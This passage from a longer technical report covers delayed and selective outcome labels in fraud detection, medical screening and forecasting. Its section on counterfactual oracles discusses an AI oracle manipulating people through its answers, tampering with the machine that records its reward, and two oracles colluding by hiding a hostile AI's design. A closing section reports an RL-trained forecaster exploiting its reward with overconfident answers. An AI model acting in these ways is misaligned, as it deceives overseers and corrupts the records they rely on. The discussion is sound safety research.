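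The bank can also report a range instead of a guess. If 900 of 1,000 labels have arrived and the model was right in 850 of those cases, its accuracy on all 1,000 must be between 85% and 95%. The range is wide in the first weeks, but it is correct even if the model's probabilities are wrong, as long as the labels that have arrived are right.

### Changes that nobody can see before the labels arrive

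A bank may hope to notice without waiting for labels that its model has stopped working, for instance because payments look unusual or the model's scores shift. Solozobov, an independent researcher, tested this on 590,540 online purchases, 3.5% of them fraudulent. He trained a simple model on the first 30 days. For each of five later 30-day periods, he compared the payments, the model's scores and its uncertainty with those from the first 30 days, without using labels.

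The monitors detected the change in all five periods when he added random noise to the amount and two other features of each payment, and again when he altered both the features and the labels. When he left the features alone and relabelled more and more frauds as genuine, until the recorded fraud rate had fallen to 0.2%, they detected nothing in any period.

They couldn't have done otherwise, because every number they used was the same as in the unaltered data. An alarm that depends only on the inputs would also miss the opposite change. If criminals take over shopping agents and order the usual kinds of goods from the usual shops, the payments will look the same, but many more of them will be fraudulent.

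The two successes are less impressive than their 100% detection rate makes them look. The added noise was so strong that one measure of change exceeded 12, far above its warning threshold of 0.25. Solozobov also counted a detection whenever the monitors' result was clearly worse than for the same period without the alteration, a comparison a real bank can't make because it has no unaltered copy of its data.

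Solozobov also simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days, using a score between 0 and 1 for how well the available evidence supports decisions. With no change in fraud, the score fell from 0.51 after 30 days to 0.04 after 180. After 60 days it was 0.42 with no change and 0.24 when the meaning of the inputs had changed. But he chose in advance how quickly each part of the score would decay, so these results follow from his assumptions and are not measurements. His suggestion that operators check some true labels at least every 30 days rests on the same assumptions.

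A better argument for early checks is that they can reveal a change that doesn't affect the inputs. Suppose the fraud rate among unflagged payments rises from 1% to 5%. The bank phones 100 randomly chosen customers each week and treats four or more frauds as a warning. If customers answer correctly, each week's calls have about a 74% chance of revealing the rise, and about a 2% chance of giving a false warning when the rate is still 1%.

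Waiting for the ordinary flow of labels is less reliable. Castellani and colleagues tested a common detector that signals a change when the model's errors on labelled cases rise. On one artificial dataset, it performed well only if more than a quarter of the cases received labels and the delay was shorter than 200 cases. Otherwise it tended to miss the change or detect it after the model had recovered.

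### Repeat scans as an early signal

If the real outcome is slow, the operator can look for an earlier signal that predicts it, called a surrogate. In AIDS treatment, for instance, doctors can measure the amount of virus in a patient's blood long before they know whether the treatment prolongs life, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) mentions.

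*Lung cancer in the emergency department* describes the NELSON trial, a Dutch-Belgian study of lung cancer screening with 15,789 participants. The trial used the growth of nodules (small spots on the lung) as an early signal of cancer. People in the screening group had a scan at the start and again after 1, 3 and 5.5 years. If doctors could not classify a nodule, they repeated the scan within three months. They referred fast-growing nodules for biopsy and left slow-growing ones until the next scheduled scan.

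The trial defined growth as an increase in volume of at least 25%, according to Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Determination of the optimum definition of growth evaluation for indeterminate pulmonary nodules*. To compare nodules, doctors convert growth into a doubling time:

doubling time = days between scans × ln 2 / ln(second volume / first volume).

A nodule that grows by 25% in 90 days has a doubling time of about 280 days. *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol* gives the trial's cancer rates for growing nodules of 100 to 300 cubic millimetres. The rate was 9.9% for doubling times of 400 days or less, 4% for those between 400 and 600 days, and 0.8% for those of more than 600 days.

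The approach avoided many false alarms. *Recommendations for Implementing Lung Cancer Screening with Low-Dose Computed Tomography in Europe* reports that 2.6% of NELSON participants had a positive result in the first round, and that 36% of positive results were cancer. NLST, an American trial without this waiting category, recalled 27% of participants, and only 3.8% of positive results were cancer. Part of the difference comes from size limits, since NLST treated any nodule of 4 millimetres or more as suspicious. NELSON still reduced deaths from lung cancer by 24% among men, so the short waits did not cancel the benefit of screening.

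Growth predicts cancer only if cancers grow noticeably between scans and harmless nodules don't. Some slow cancers take as long as 1,346 days to double, according to *Solitary pulmonary nodule and the surgeon*. Such a tumour grows by about 5% in 90 days and takes about 433 days to pass the 25% threshold, so it would count as stable at the repeat scan. Nodules that aren't cancer can also grow, and one that doubles in less than 20 days is usually an infection or inflammation.

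### Combining early signals

With card payments, the next few purchases can also provide an early signal. Nguyen and colleagues found that more than 90% of compromised cards had at least one further payment within a day of the first fraud, and about 70% had three. If a card is suddenly used abroad, more payments in the same area suggest that the owner is travelling, whereas a rapid series of purchases may point to a thief. A model that also used later payments detected fraud better than one that used only earlier payments. Using later payments this way assumes that cardholders and thieves behave differently, which may not be true if both use the same shopping software.

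Economists combine several early signals into a surrogate index, a prediction of the slow outcome based on the quick ones. Suppose a bank wants to know how many disputes will follow if it lets more agents' payments through. In its old records, 0.5% of payments led to a dispute when the customer confirmed delivery within a week, and 8% did when she didn't. If customers confirm delivery for 70% of the new payments, the index predicts a dispute rate of

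0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 8% = 2.75%.

The bank has this figure after a week instead of four months. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three conditions that Athey and colleagues, who developed the method, need for such a prediction. Here is what they mean for the bank:

- The payments let through under the new policy must be comparable with those under the old one, which the bank can arrange by assigning payments to the two policies at random.
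- The policy must affect disputes only in ways that the early signals capture. If it also lets in agents that delete the bank's notices, disputes will fall for a reason that delivery confirmations don't show.
- The early signals must predict disputes as well for the new payments as for the old ones. If agents confirm deliveries automatically, a confirmation no longer means that the customer has seen the goods.

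The last condition is the most doubtful for flagged inputs. An early signal relies on a learned link between something observable and something people care about, so the change that broke the model's concept mapping may have broken this link too.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the index's predictions with the actual outcome, revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimates of a policy's average effect were indistinguishable from estimates based on the full 18 months. Early revenue helped predict later revenue, but policies chosen simply to increase revenue in the first one to six months did not do detectably better than the existing policy.

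Companies often use a cruder version called the "autosurrogate". *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes it as using the effect on a quantity during a short experiment, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, to estimate the long-term effect on the same quantity. A bank would be doing this if it doubled its first month's disputes to predict the eventual total. The prediction would be wrong if shopping agents changed how quickly customers complain.

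### Consistency checks on forecasts

Sometimes we can show that forecasts about distant events are wrong before the outcomes are known. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that inflation will exceed 10% next year and a 35% chance that it will exceed 12%. Inflation can't pass 12% without passing 10%, so at least one of these probabilities must be wrong. Changing both to 32.5% would improve the total Brier score whatever inflation turned out to be.

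This check needs logically related questions, and it tests only whether the answers fit together. A model that gives 2% for the first question and 1% for the second passes, even if inflation is almost certain to reach 15%. A model trained only to be consistent could therefore learn to give answers that are consistent but wrong. The check is useful for finding forecasts that need a closer look, but it can't replace the observed outcome.

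### What delay costs a model that learns as it goes

A model waiting for labels may repeat the same mistake many times. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) works out how much this can increase a learner's regret, which is how much more reward it would have received by following the best single strategy from the start.

The effect of delay on regret depends on how the cases arise. Delay adds a limited amount to the regret if the cases are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but it multiplies the guaranteed limit on regret if they can come in any order, including the worst one for the learner.

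Take again the bank that lets through ten flagged payments a day and waits 30 days for disputes, so that about 300 labels are always outstanding. Suppose that without delay the regret after n payments is at most √n, where one unit is the most a single decision can gain or lose. Setting the unknown constants to one gives the following limits.

| Payments so far | No delay | 300 labels outstanding, stable conditions | 300 labels outstanding, worst case |
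|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 400 | 1,735 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 17,349 |

Under stable conditions, the delay quadruples the limit after 10,000 payments but raises it by only 30% after a million. In the worst case, the limit stays about 17 times as high. Fraud is probably between these two cases, because criminals change their methods. If they switched to a new method every month, many labels would describe a method they had already given up.

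The worst-case figure comes from running several copies of a learning program and giving each payment to a copy that isn't waiting for a label. With 300 labels outstanding, the bank needs 301 copies. Each copy receives the label for one payment before it sees the next, so it learns as if there were no delay, but from only one payment in 301. The proof assumes that the program's decision doesn't affect the length of the delay. That is a problem for a bank that blocks some payments, since a blocked payment never produces a dispute.

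Joulani and colleagues also show that when delays are random and independent, the number of outstanding labels depends mainly on the average delay, so a few very late disputes do little harm. A bank's larger problem is that most of its payments are genuine and get their labels only when the waiting period ends. If 90% of flagged payments wait 120 days and the other 10% are frauds that cardholders report after ten days on average, the average delay is 109 days. Provisionally labelling a payment genuine if no one has reported it after 30 days would cut the average to about 28 days. Based on the earlier reporting curve, 1.6% of those provisional labels would be wrong at first.

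A bank can store labels and retrain its model in batches instead of updating it every time a label arrives. Amekoe and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data and about 6.5 million real bank transfers. When labels were late, the models retrained in batches generally made better predictions. Retraining once a month adds about 15 days on average to each label's delay, which is a large increase if labels take ten days to arrive but a small one if they take 120.

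## Outcomes that never appear or that the decision has changed

Some labels never arrive, however long a bank waits. A blocked payment, for example, never leads to a dispute. Other labels arrive but are misleading because somebody's decision changed the outcome. An investigator may warn a shop about a suspicious order, and the shop may cancel it before any charge reaches the cardholder's statement. Nobody complains, so a bank that labels payments by dispute will record an attempted theft as a genuine purchase.

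### Labels that the decision hides

Outcome labels are selective when they exist only for cases that received a particular decision. Lakkaraju and colleagues described this problem in a 2017 study of bail, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains their example. A court learns whether a defendant appears and whether she commits another crime only if the judge releases her before trial, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done. According to *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), child-welfare agencies similarly see some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only in the cases they chose to investigate.

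The gap matters more because the decision is usually meant to separate cases that differ, so the hidden cases don't resemble the visible ones. Suppose a bank's model blocks 1,000 of 10,000 payments, and 500 of the blocked payments and 90 of the others are fraudulent. The true fraud rate is 5.9%, but it is only 1% among the payments that can get a label. The labels for training a new model would include only 90 of the 590 frauds, all of which the old model missed. Lending has the same problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent how accurate and fair a credit-scoring algorithm is for all applicants.

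Manapat, who worked at the online payment processor Stripe, gives an example of this in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. Engineers train a fraud model, block every payment that scores above 50 out of 100, and train a new model in the same way a year later. The new model looks much worse. Manapat attributes the decline to the old model, which had kept many frauds out of the new training data, though the engineers might blame thieves for changing their methods.

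Retraining on visible cases can also reinforce a mistake. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a simple example. Put in terms of a lender, every applicant would repay, but only 10% have a long credit history. The model has one adjustable number, which sets how much a long history raises the predicted chance of repayment and a short one lowers it. If the lender could see everyone's outcome, training would set the number to zero and the lender would accept everybody. If the number starts even slightly above zero, the lender accepts only the 10% with long histories. They all repay, so retraining pushes the number to the highest value allowed. The lender still refuses the other 90%, now with great confidence, and its records show a perfect success rate.

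Correcting for hidden outcomes is harder when the decision-maker knew something that the data omit, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out. Researchers who compare an algorithm's bail decisions with those of judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues did in 2018, have to allow for this. For example, a judge may jail a defendant for threatening a witness in court, which the algorithm's data don't mention. Researchers who match that defendant with a released one of the same age and criminal record can't safely assume that both would have behaved alike.

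### Verification bias in medical tests

Medical researchers know a similar error as verification bias. It arises when doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients whose first test looked bad, and researchers then study only patients who had both tests. Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983.

Suppose a scan-reading program marks 200 of 2,000 patients as suspicious. Doctors biopsy all 200 and find 80 cancers. They also biopsy 180 of the other 1,800 patients and find four cancers. A study that counts only biopsied patients will report that the program caught 80 of 84 cancers, or 95%. But those 180 were only a tenth of the patients the program cleared, so there were probably about 40 cancers among all 1,800, and the program caught about 80 of 120, or 67%.

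The study would also overstate the false alarm rate. The program marked 120 of the 296 biopsied patients without cancer as suspicious, or 41%, compared with about 120 of all 1,880 patients without cancer, or 6%.

Scaling up from the 180 patients works if doctors chose them at random. If doctors chose patients with worrying symptoms, 40 is probably too high an estimate of the missed cancers.

### Letting a random share through

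A bank can recover hidden outcomes by releasing a small random share of the payments it would otherwise block:

1. The bank decides what it would normally do with a flagged payment and records the decision.
2. A random draw determines whether to let the payment through anyway. The bank records the probability of release.
3. The bank waits for the outcome and labels the payment by its usual criterion.
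4. When it estimates totals or trains a model, the bank counts each released payment as one divided by its probability of release.

For example, a bank has 10,000 flagged payments and releases 2% of them, or 200. By the end of the dispute period, 30 of the 200 have proved fraudulent. Each released payment had a 1 in 50 chance of release, so it stands for 50 payments. The bank estimates 30 × 50 = 1,500 frauds, a rate of 15%. The usual 95% margin of error is

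1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 5 percentage points,

so the true number is probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

If each payment is worth $200 and the bank recovers nothing, the 30 frauds cost it $6,000. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many releases and cost about $24,000. From the releases, the bank learns that about 85% of the flagged payments are legitimate, which it could not have learned by waiting. Blocking them all would therefore turn away roughly 8,500 legitimate purchases.

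Stripe has used this method. Nathan's *Train, Evaluate, Repeat* lists evaluating a model that changes its own outcomes as one of three major problems the company solved in building its fraud system. Manapat illustrates the calculation with invented figures. Of a million payments, 100,000 score above 50, and the company lets 5% of those through. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 are fraudulent, which implies about 80,000 frauds among the high scores. Another 10,000 frauds score below 50, so the model catches about 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%. Without the weights, it would appear to catch only 4,000 of 14,000, or 29%.

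The company can use the same sample to test a rule it has never used. If it is considering blocking payments above 62 instead of 50, it can look at the released payments on either side of 62.

A company can reduce the cost by varying the chance of release with the score. Manapat suggests releasing many payments that score just above 50, where the model is least certain, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 of those near 100. But an honest payment released with a 1 in 1,000 chance is weighted as 1,000 honest payments, so a single release can change the estimate a great deal. Releasing the same share at every score is safer for flagged inputs, because the alarm means the score may not show which cases are uncertain.

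The draw has to be random, and every kind of case that the estimate covers needs some chance of release. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections for an unrepresentative sample often fail with selective labels, even if the data contain everything the decision-maker knew. This can happen when the bank always blocks payments above a certain score, because no weighting of the payments below that score can show what would have happened to those above it.

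A random sample is also evidence only about the period it came from. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) studies how a bank can use random audits to decide which payments to approve or block automatically. It proves that past audits can't guarantee a limit on the current error rate unless the bank assumes something about how fast that rate can change. Without that assumption, future labels could all be good or all be bad and still be consistent with the past audits.

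Deng sets an allowance for change in advance. Suppose audits show with high confidence that at most 1% of automatically approved payments are fraudulent, but the evidence is four months old on average. If the bank allows for a rise of 0.2 points a month, it should assume that up to 1.8% are fraudulent now. More audits would tighten the estimate but take up investigators' time. In Deng's tests with simulated audits on financial-crime data, too few audits delayed automation and too many eventually increased the workload.

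### When random release is too dangerous

Releasing even a small random share is too risky if one case could be catastrophic. If ten of the 10,000 flagged cases could each destroy the bank, releasing 2% at random has an 18% chance of letting at least one of them through. The bank therefore has to remove any case that could exceed its ceiling on losses before the draw. It then can't estimate the fraud rate among the removed cases, because a low rate among $200 payments is little evidence about $10 million transfers.

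*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains how differences between decision-makers can reveal some of the hidden outcomes without anyone deliberately releasing blocked cases. Suppose a bank assigns flagged payments at random to two investigators, and each handles 1,000. The strict one approves 600, including 12 frauds, and the lenient one approves 900, including 57. If the lenient investigator would approve everything the strict one approves, the extra 300 payments contain about 45 frauds, a rate of 15%. The bank therefore learns about some payments that the strict investigator would block, but nothing about the 10% that both would block.

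De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using human labels to fill in outcomes where experts consistently agree. This may help with familiar cases, but experts can agree because they share a misconception. Relying on their agreement is especially risky when an input was flagged as unlike past ones.

Valdrighi and colleagues instead put a range on each hidden label and train the model for the worst case within that range. They prove that each retrained model stays within a limited distance of the one that complete labels would have produced. In a simulated lending market, the two models performed almost equally well. The method needs a reasonable starting range, because if the chance of repayment could be anything from 0% to 100%, the guarantee still holds but may be too loose to help.

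### When treatment changes the label

A label can also mislead when no outcomes are missing. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. These patients had received intensive care, which lowered their death rate.

Suppose 20 out of 100 asthma patients would die with ordinary care, but they get intensive care and only five die. Of 100 other patients, who get ordinary care, ten die. The model correctly learns that asthma patients die half as often as the others. If a hospital uses the model to decide who needs less care, the hospital will take away the intensive care that kept asthma deaths at five.

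The hospital needs to know what would happen to the same patient under each treatment. Recording the treatment next to the outcome helps, but if nearly every asthma patient received intensive care, the data contain little evidence of how such patients fare without it. Doctors can't ethically withhold intensive care at random to find out, but a bank can decide at random whether to phone a customer about a $200 payment and compare the results.

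*Ground(less) Truth* notes that a human annotator's label doesn't depend on the decision made, whereas people see an outcome only under that decision.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

A prediction can also cause the outcome that confirms it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. A model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and the hospital treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the best prospects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would benefit most no longer get it.

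A made-up example shows why the hospital may not notice. When it treated everyone, 60 of 100 patients with slow tumours and 40 of 100 with fast ones survived for six months. Under the new policy, 60 patients in the slow group still survive, but only 20 in the fast group do. A common measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, so the model appears more accurate even though 20 more patients died.

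A fall in accuracy can be a good sign for the same reason. If doctors give an effective drug to patients at high risk of a heart attack, fewer of them have one, and their outcomes become more like those of low-risk patients. The model then ranks patients less well because the treatment worked. The table gives the results that van Amsterdam and colleagues derive for two groups of patients whom the hospital previously treated alike.

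| Old policy | New policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | Treat high-risk patients | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat everyone | Treat only high-risk patients | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat no one | Treat patients with good prospects | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with good prospects | Harmful | Beneficial |

They also show that if a model's probabilities are well calibrated both before and after the hospital starts using it, then the new treatment decisions have changed nobody's risk, and the model was useless for making them.

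These results come from proofs and simulations, so they don't measure how many real hospitals have such a model. In the simulations, harmful models could gain more than 0.1 in AUC even without extreme treatment effects.

Coma is a more serious example, because the decision can leave no survivors whose recovery would show that the prediction was wrong. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes doctors who predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support, after which the patient dies. The recorded outcome matches the prediction whether or not the patient could have recovered. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that doctors also have trouble learning from patients who would have died anyway, because the prediction changed how those patients died.

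Such a mistake could last for years. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that advises against ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. Some stem-cell transplant patients are in this group. If ECMO improves, it might save them, but the hospital no longer tries it on them and so has no new outcomes to correct the old estimate.

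### Performative prediction

Performative prediction is a mathematical framework for models that change the data they are meant to predict. Valdrighi and colleagues summarise the original version, in which Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the cases and outcomes that appear when people use the model θ. The model that best fits last year's data may fit badly once people act on its predictions, so its owner retrains it on the new data, which changes the data again.

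Suppose a bank uses a model to predict next month's fraud rate and increases its security checks when the prediction is high, so that a prediction of *p* percent leads to an actual rate of 12 − 0.5*p* percent. A prediction of 12% leads to a rate of 6%. If the bank retrains the model to predict 6%, it relaxes its checks and the rate rises to 9%. Further retraining gives rates of 7.5% and then 8.25%. The rates approach 8%, where the prediction matches the actual rate and retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

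If fraud responded more strongly, with an actual rate of 20 − 1.5*p*, a prediction of 8% would still come true, but retraining would move other predictions further from it. Starting from a prediction of 9%, repeated retraining would lead to rates of 6.5%, 10.25% and then about 4.6%.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable model if

ε × β / γ < 1.

Here ε (epsilon) measures how much the data change when the model changes, β (beta) measures how much the training signal changes when the data change, and γ (gamma) measures how sharply the training error curves around its minimum. If the bank trains on squared error, the ratio is 0.5 in the first example and 1.5 in the second. The proof assumes that the owner sees all the outcomes, so its result may not hold when labels are selective.

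The framework is useful because it distinguishes a model that retraining no longer changes from one that improves outcomes. If doctors withdraw life support whenever a model predicts death, its predictions of death come true, and retraining gives no reason to change them. Perdomo and colleagues also define a performatively optimal model, which has the lowest error on the data that results from its own use. This standard also measures only accuracy, so a hospital could meet it by making deaths easier to predict.

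### The counterfactual oracle

One way to avoid self-fulfilling predictions is to score a system only on answers that nobody has read. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. Those answers can still influence events. If an oracle predicts that a company will fail, investors who believe it may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. The paper assumes the worst case, in which the oracle is highly intelligent and would manipulate people through its answers if this increased its reward.

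They ask it about something measurable, such as a share price in three months. The oracle answers, and a random draw decides what happens next. Usually, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero and shut it down before they read the answer. Occasionally, they hide the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automated system then waits for the real price, compares it with the hidden answer, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

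R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the actual result, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a scoring rule that gives the highest average reward for an honest estimate, such as the negative of the squared error.

The oracle is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads, so its best strategy is to predict what will happen if its answer stays hidden. Because a hidden answer can't affect what happens, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) concludes that the oracle no longer has an incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

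The random draw serves much the same purpose as the random release of blocked payments. In both cases, the system makes a prediction and nobody acts on it, so the outcome can serve as a fair label. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a more general version, in which people label a random subset of cases chosen after the system has made its decisions. If the system can't predict which cases will be chosen, it can't behave differently on them.

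Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody sees the prediction, a company earns between 0 and 25. If people see it, the company earns 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted profit, so one that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 when the published prediction is 6. After the network trained only on cases where the prediction was erased before anyone saw it, its error fell to zero on those cases but not on published predictions.

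An oracle trained on published predictions could eliminate that remaining error by predicting 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The prediction would be exactly right only because publishing it had raised the company's profit by 75%. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle gives up accuracy about the published case to avoid such answers.

Predicting what would happen if nobody heard the prediction can be useful when the question is about a danger. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out to be wrong because someone acted on them. An oracle that predicts a bridge will collapse if nobody hears the warning is useful even if engineers then repair the bridge. This kind of oracle is less useful to someone who wants to know what a share price will be next month, after the forecast is public.

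### What the oracle costs and what can go wrong

The operators cannot use the answers they erase. With an erasure rate of 2%, they must ask an oracle roughly 50,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers, and they can score each answer only once its outcome is known. They must also ensure that the outcome occurs without the answer, or there will be nothing to score. For example, if they ask whether a treatment works and then erase the reply, somebody must still test the treatment.

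After an erasure, operators are tempted to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this, because the first oracle could anticipate it and predict a world in which people had read the second answer. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, think operators will break the rule in practice, perhaps by rewording the question. The supposedly hidden prediction would then influence the outcome used to score it.

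The design also depends on a record that the oracle can't alter. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) suggests keeping the oracle's answer isolated until the true result is known, then using a very simple program to measure the distance between the two. In a reply, Alex Turner objects that the program still runs on a physical machine, which a capable system might find a way to manipulate. Wei Dai agrees that training might produce a system that tries to change the recorded result, but considers the risk smaller than if people had read the answer first.

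He also points out that rewarding a system for its current answer doesn't guarantee that it will optimize only for that reward. A system that had learned to increase its reward on later questions might use an answer that people read today to make those questions easier, and the erasures don't remove this incentive.

The most practical objection is that there may be more than one oracle. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each build one and ask it about semiconductor prices. When OpenAI erases an answer, people can still read DeepMind's, so OpenAI's oracle has to predict the effect of DeepMind's prediction, and vice versa.

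Suppose that, for the company that would have earned 6, either prediction published alone affects profit as in the experiment. If one oracle publishes 6, the other learns to predict 7.8. The first then learns to predict 8.88, the second 9.53, and both approach 10.5, the self-fulfilling answer that erasure was supposed to prevent. This happens even though each oracle is scored only when its own answer is hidden.

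*Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* describes a more speculative danger, in which two oracles cooperate without communicating. Each oracle hides the design of a hostile AI in its answer, and that AI would reward the other oracle. Whether they would do this depends on how they reason about each other's choices and on the operators' other precautions.

Operators could keep the two oracles' answers from drifting towards 10.5 by using the same random draw for both, so that people read either both answers or neither. Competing companies would have to agree on the draw, and each would have to erase its own forecast whenever the other did.

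## Late outcomes compared with human labels as training data

Once a bank has waited for its outcome labels and corrected for the missing ones, it can use them to retrain the model whose concept mapping failed. It will usually also have human labels from investigators who checked a few of the payments on the first day. The human labels are more recent but far fewer, so the bank has to decide how much weight to give each kind.

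### Two models for two kinds of fraud label

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested this on more than 75 million online purchases by European cardholders, made during two periods between September 2013 and May 2015. The two periods total 432 days, and about 0.2% of the purchases were fraudulent.

The researchers replayed the payments day by day. Each day a model ranked the new payments by risk, and the researchers assumed that investigators could check the 100 riskiest cards. The model received the labels for recent payments on those cards immediately and the labels for all other payments a week later. The researchers assumed that cardholders would have reported any fraud by then.

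The simplest way to use both kinds of label is to pool them in one training set. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues compared this with training one model on 15 days of investigators' labels and another on eight days of late labels, then averaging the two models' fraud probabilities for each new payment. If the first model gave a payment 0.9 and the second gave it 0.5, the payment scored 0.7. A payment therefore ranked at the top only if both models gave it a high probability.

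The table shows how often the alerts were right. The last column gives the AUC for ranking frauds above genuine payments.

| Labels used for training | Correct alerts, 2013–14 | Correct alerts, 2014–15 | AUC over all payments, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds, in two separate models | 75% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Investigators' labels only | 73% | 73% | 0.87 |
| Correct labels for every payment of the past week (impossible in practice) | 58% | 63% | 0.96 |
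| Both kinds, pooled | 54% | 61% | 0.91 |
| Late labels only | 50% | 57% | 0.94 |

Some of these alerts were for the same card. When cards are counted instead of alerts, investigators who checked 100 cards a day in the second period would have found about 37 compromised cards with the two models and 25 with the pooled model.

### Why pooling the labels did worse

In a pooled training set, the late labels far outnumber the investigators' labels. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the experiment. The pooled model learned from 700 investigators' labels and roughly 2.6 million late labels (16 days at about 160,000 payments a day).

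The researchers partly made up for the rarity of fraud by training each of their model's 100 decision trees on all the frauds and an equal number of randomly chosen genuine payments. A rough calculation from their averages suggests that about 390 of the investigators' 700 labels were frauds, compared with nearly 4,900 frauds from the late labels. The other 310 or so were false alarms, genuine payments that had looked fraudulent. On average, fewer than one of these would have reached each tree, so the pooled model was trained on almost none of the examples that could have helped it avoid false alarms. In the 2013–14 data, 56% of the pooled model's alerts were correct, compared with 70% for the two separate models.

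The late labels were also out of date. In the table, a model with correct labels for the past week did better than one whose labels were a week old, although both learned from about the same number of payments. To test a larger change, the researchers joined payments from October 2013 directly to those from September 2014. In the first month, 75% to 79% of each method's alerts were correct. In the second, that share fell to 37% for late labels alone, 39% for the pooled model and 59% for the two models together. The two models together also did best on two other pairs of months joined this way. A bank whose customers suddenly start using shopping agents would face a similar jump while relying on late labels that mostly describe human shoppers.

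A model trained on late labels mostly learns how fraud differs from ordinary shopping, while a model trained on investigators' labels learns how fraud differs from shopping that looks like it. This explains why correct labels for every recent payment gave the best ranking overall but a much worse list of the riskiest payments. It also explains why the usual correction for selective labels did not help. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues reweighted the investigators' labels to resemble all payments, the share of alerts that were correct fell from 73% to 68% in the later data, because the correction gave the least weight to the riskiest cases.

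Both kinds of label in the experiment appear to come from the same historical record, released to the model at different times, so the comparison is about timing and about which payments get labels. It doesn't show that investigators are more accurate than disputes. Real investigators also phone the cardholder, who already knows whether she made the purchase. Their verdict is therefore partly an outcome label, obtained without waiting for her to read her statement. The owners of the diamond in the vault have no one they can ask for the outcome early.

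### Forecasters trained on what happened

Forecasting is a better test of labels that come from waiting, because no human labeller can know next month's election result. Several groups have trained language models on such labels, usually with a reward based on the Brier score, where lower is better. If a model gives an event a 70% chance, its score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, a model that gives 70% will average 0.21, and one that gives 100% will average 0.30. Training on this score therefore rewards a model for giving its honest estimate.

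In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from Polymarket and 100,000 generated by software. The model saw news headlines from before the date of each forecast. It trained on each question only once, in date order, because a second pass would have let it memorise the outcomes. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts from the trained model scored 0.190, where lower is better. The untrained model scored 0.215, and OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, scored 0.202.

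Outcome labels alone did not produce sensible forecasts. With the standard training method, 39% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. The model makes several attempts at each question, and the method compares their rewards and divides the differences by the spread of the rewards. To see why this encourages overconfidence, suppose an event has a true chance of 90%, and the model forecasts 90% in one attempt and 100% in another.

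- If the event happens, the Brier scores are 0.01 and 0, so the bolder forecast wins by 0.01.
- If it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.81 and 1, so the bolder forecast loses by 0.19.

The bolder forecast scores 0.01 better nine times out of ten and 0.19 worse the tenth time, so it is worse on average. But dividing by the spread makes the two differences the same size. The bolder forecast then does better on average, and the model learns to forecast 100%.

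Turtel and colleagues removed the division, and the share of extreme forecasts fell to 8%. But some answers switched between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish, because the reward depended only on the final number. They added penalties for foreign-language passages, nonsense and failing to explain the answer, which reduced both problems but didn't eliminate them.

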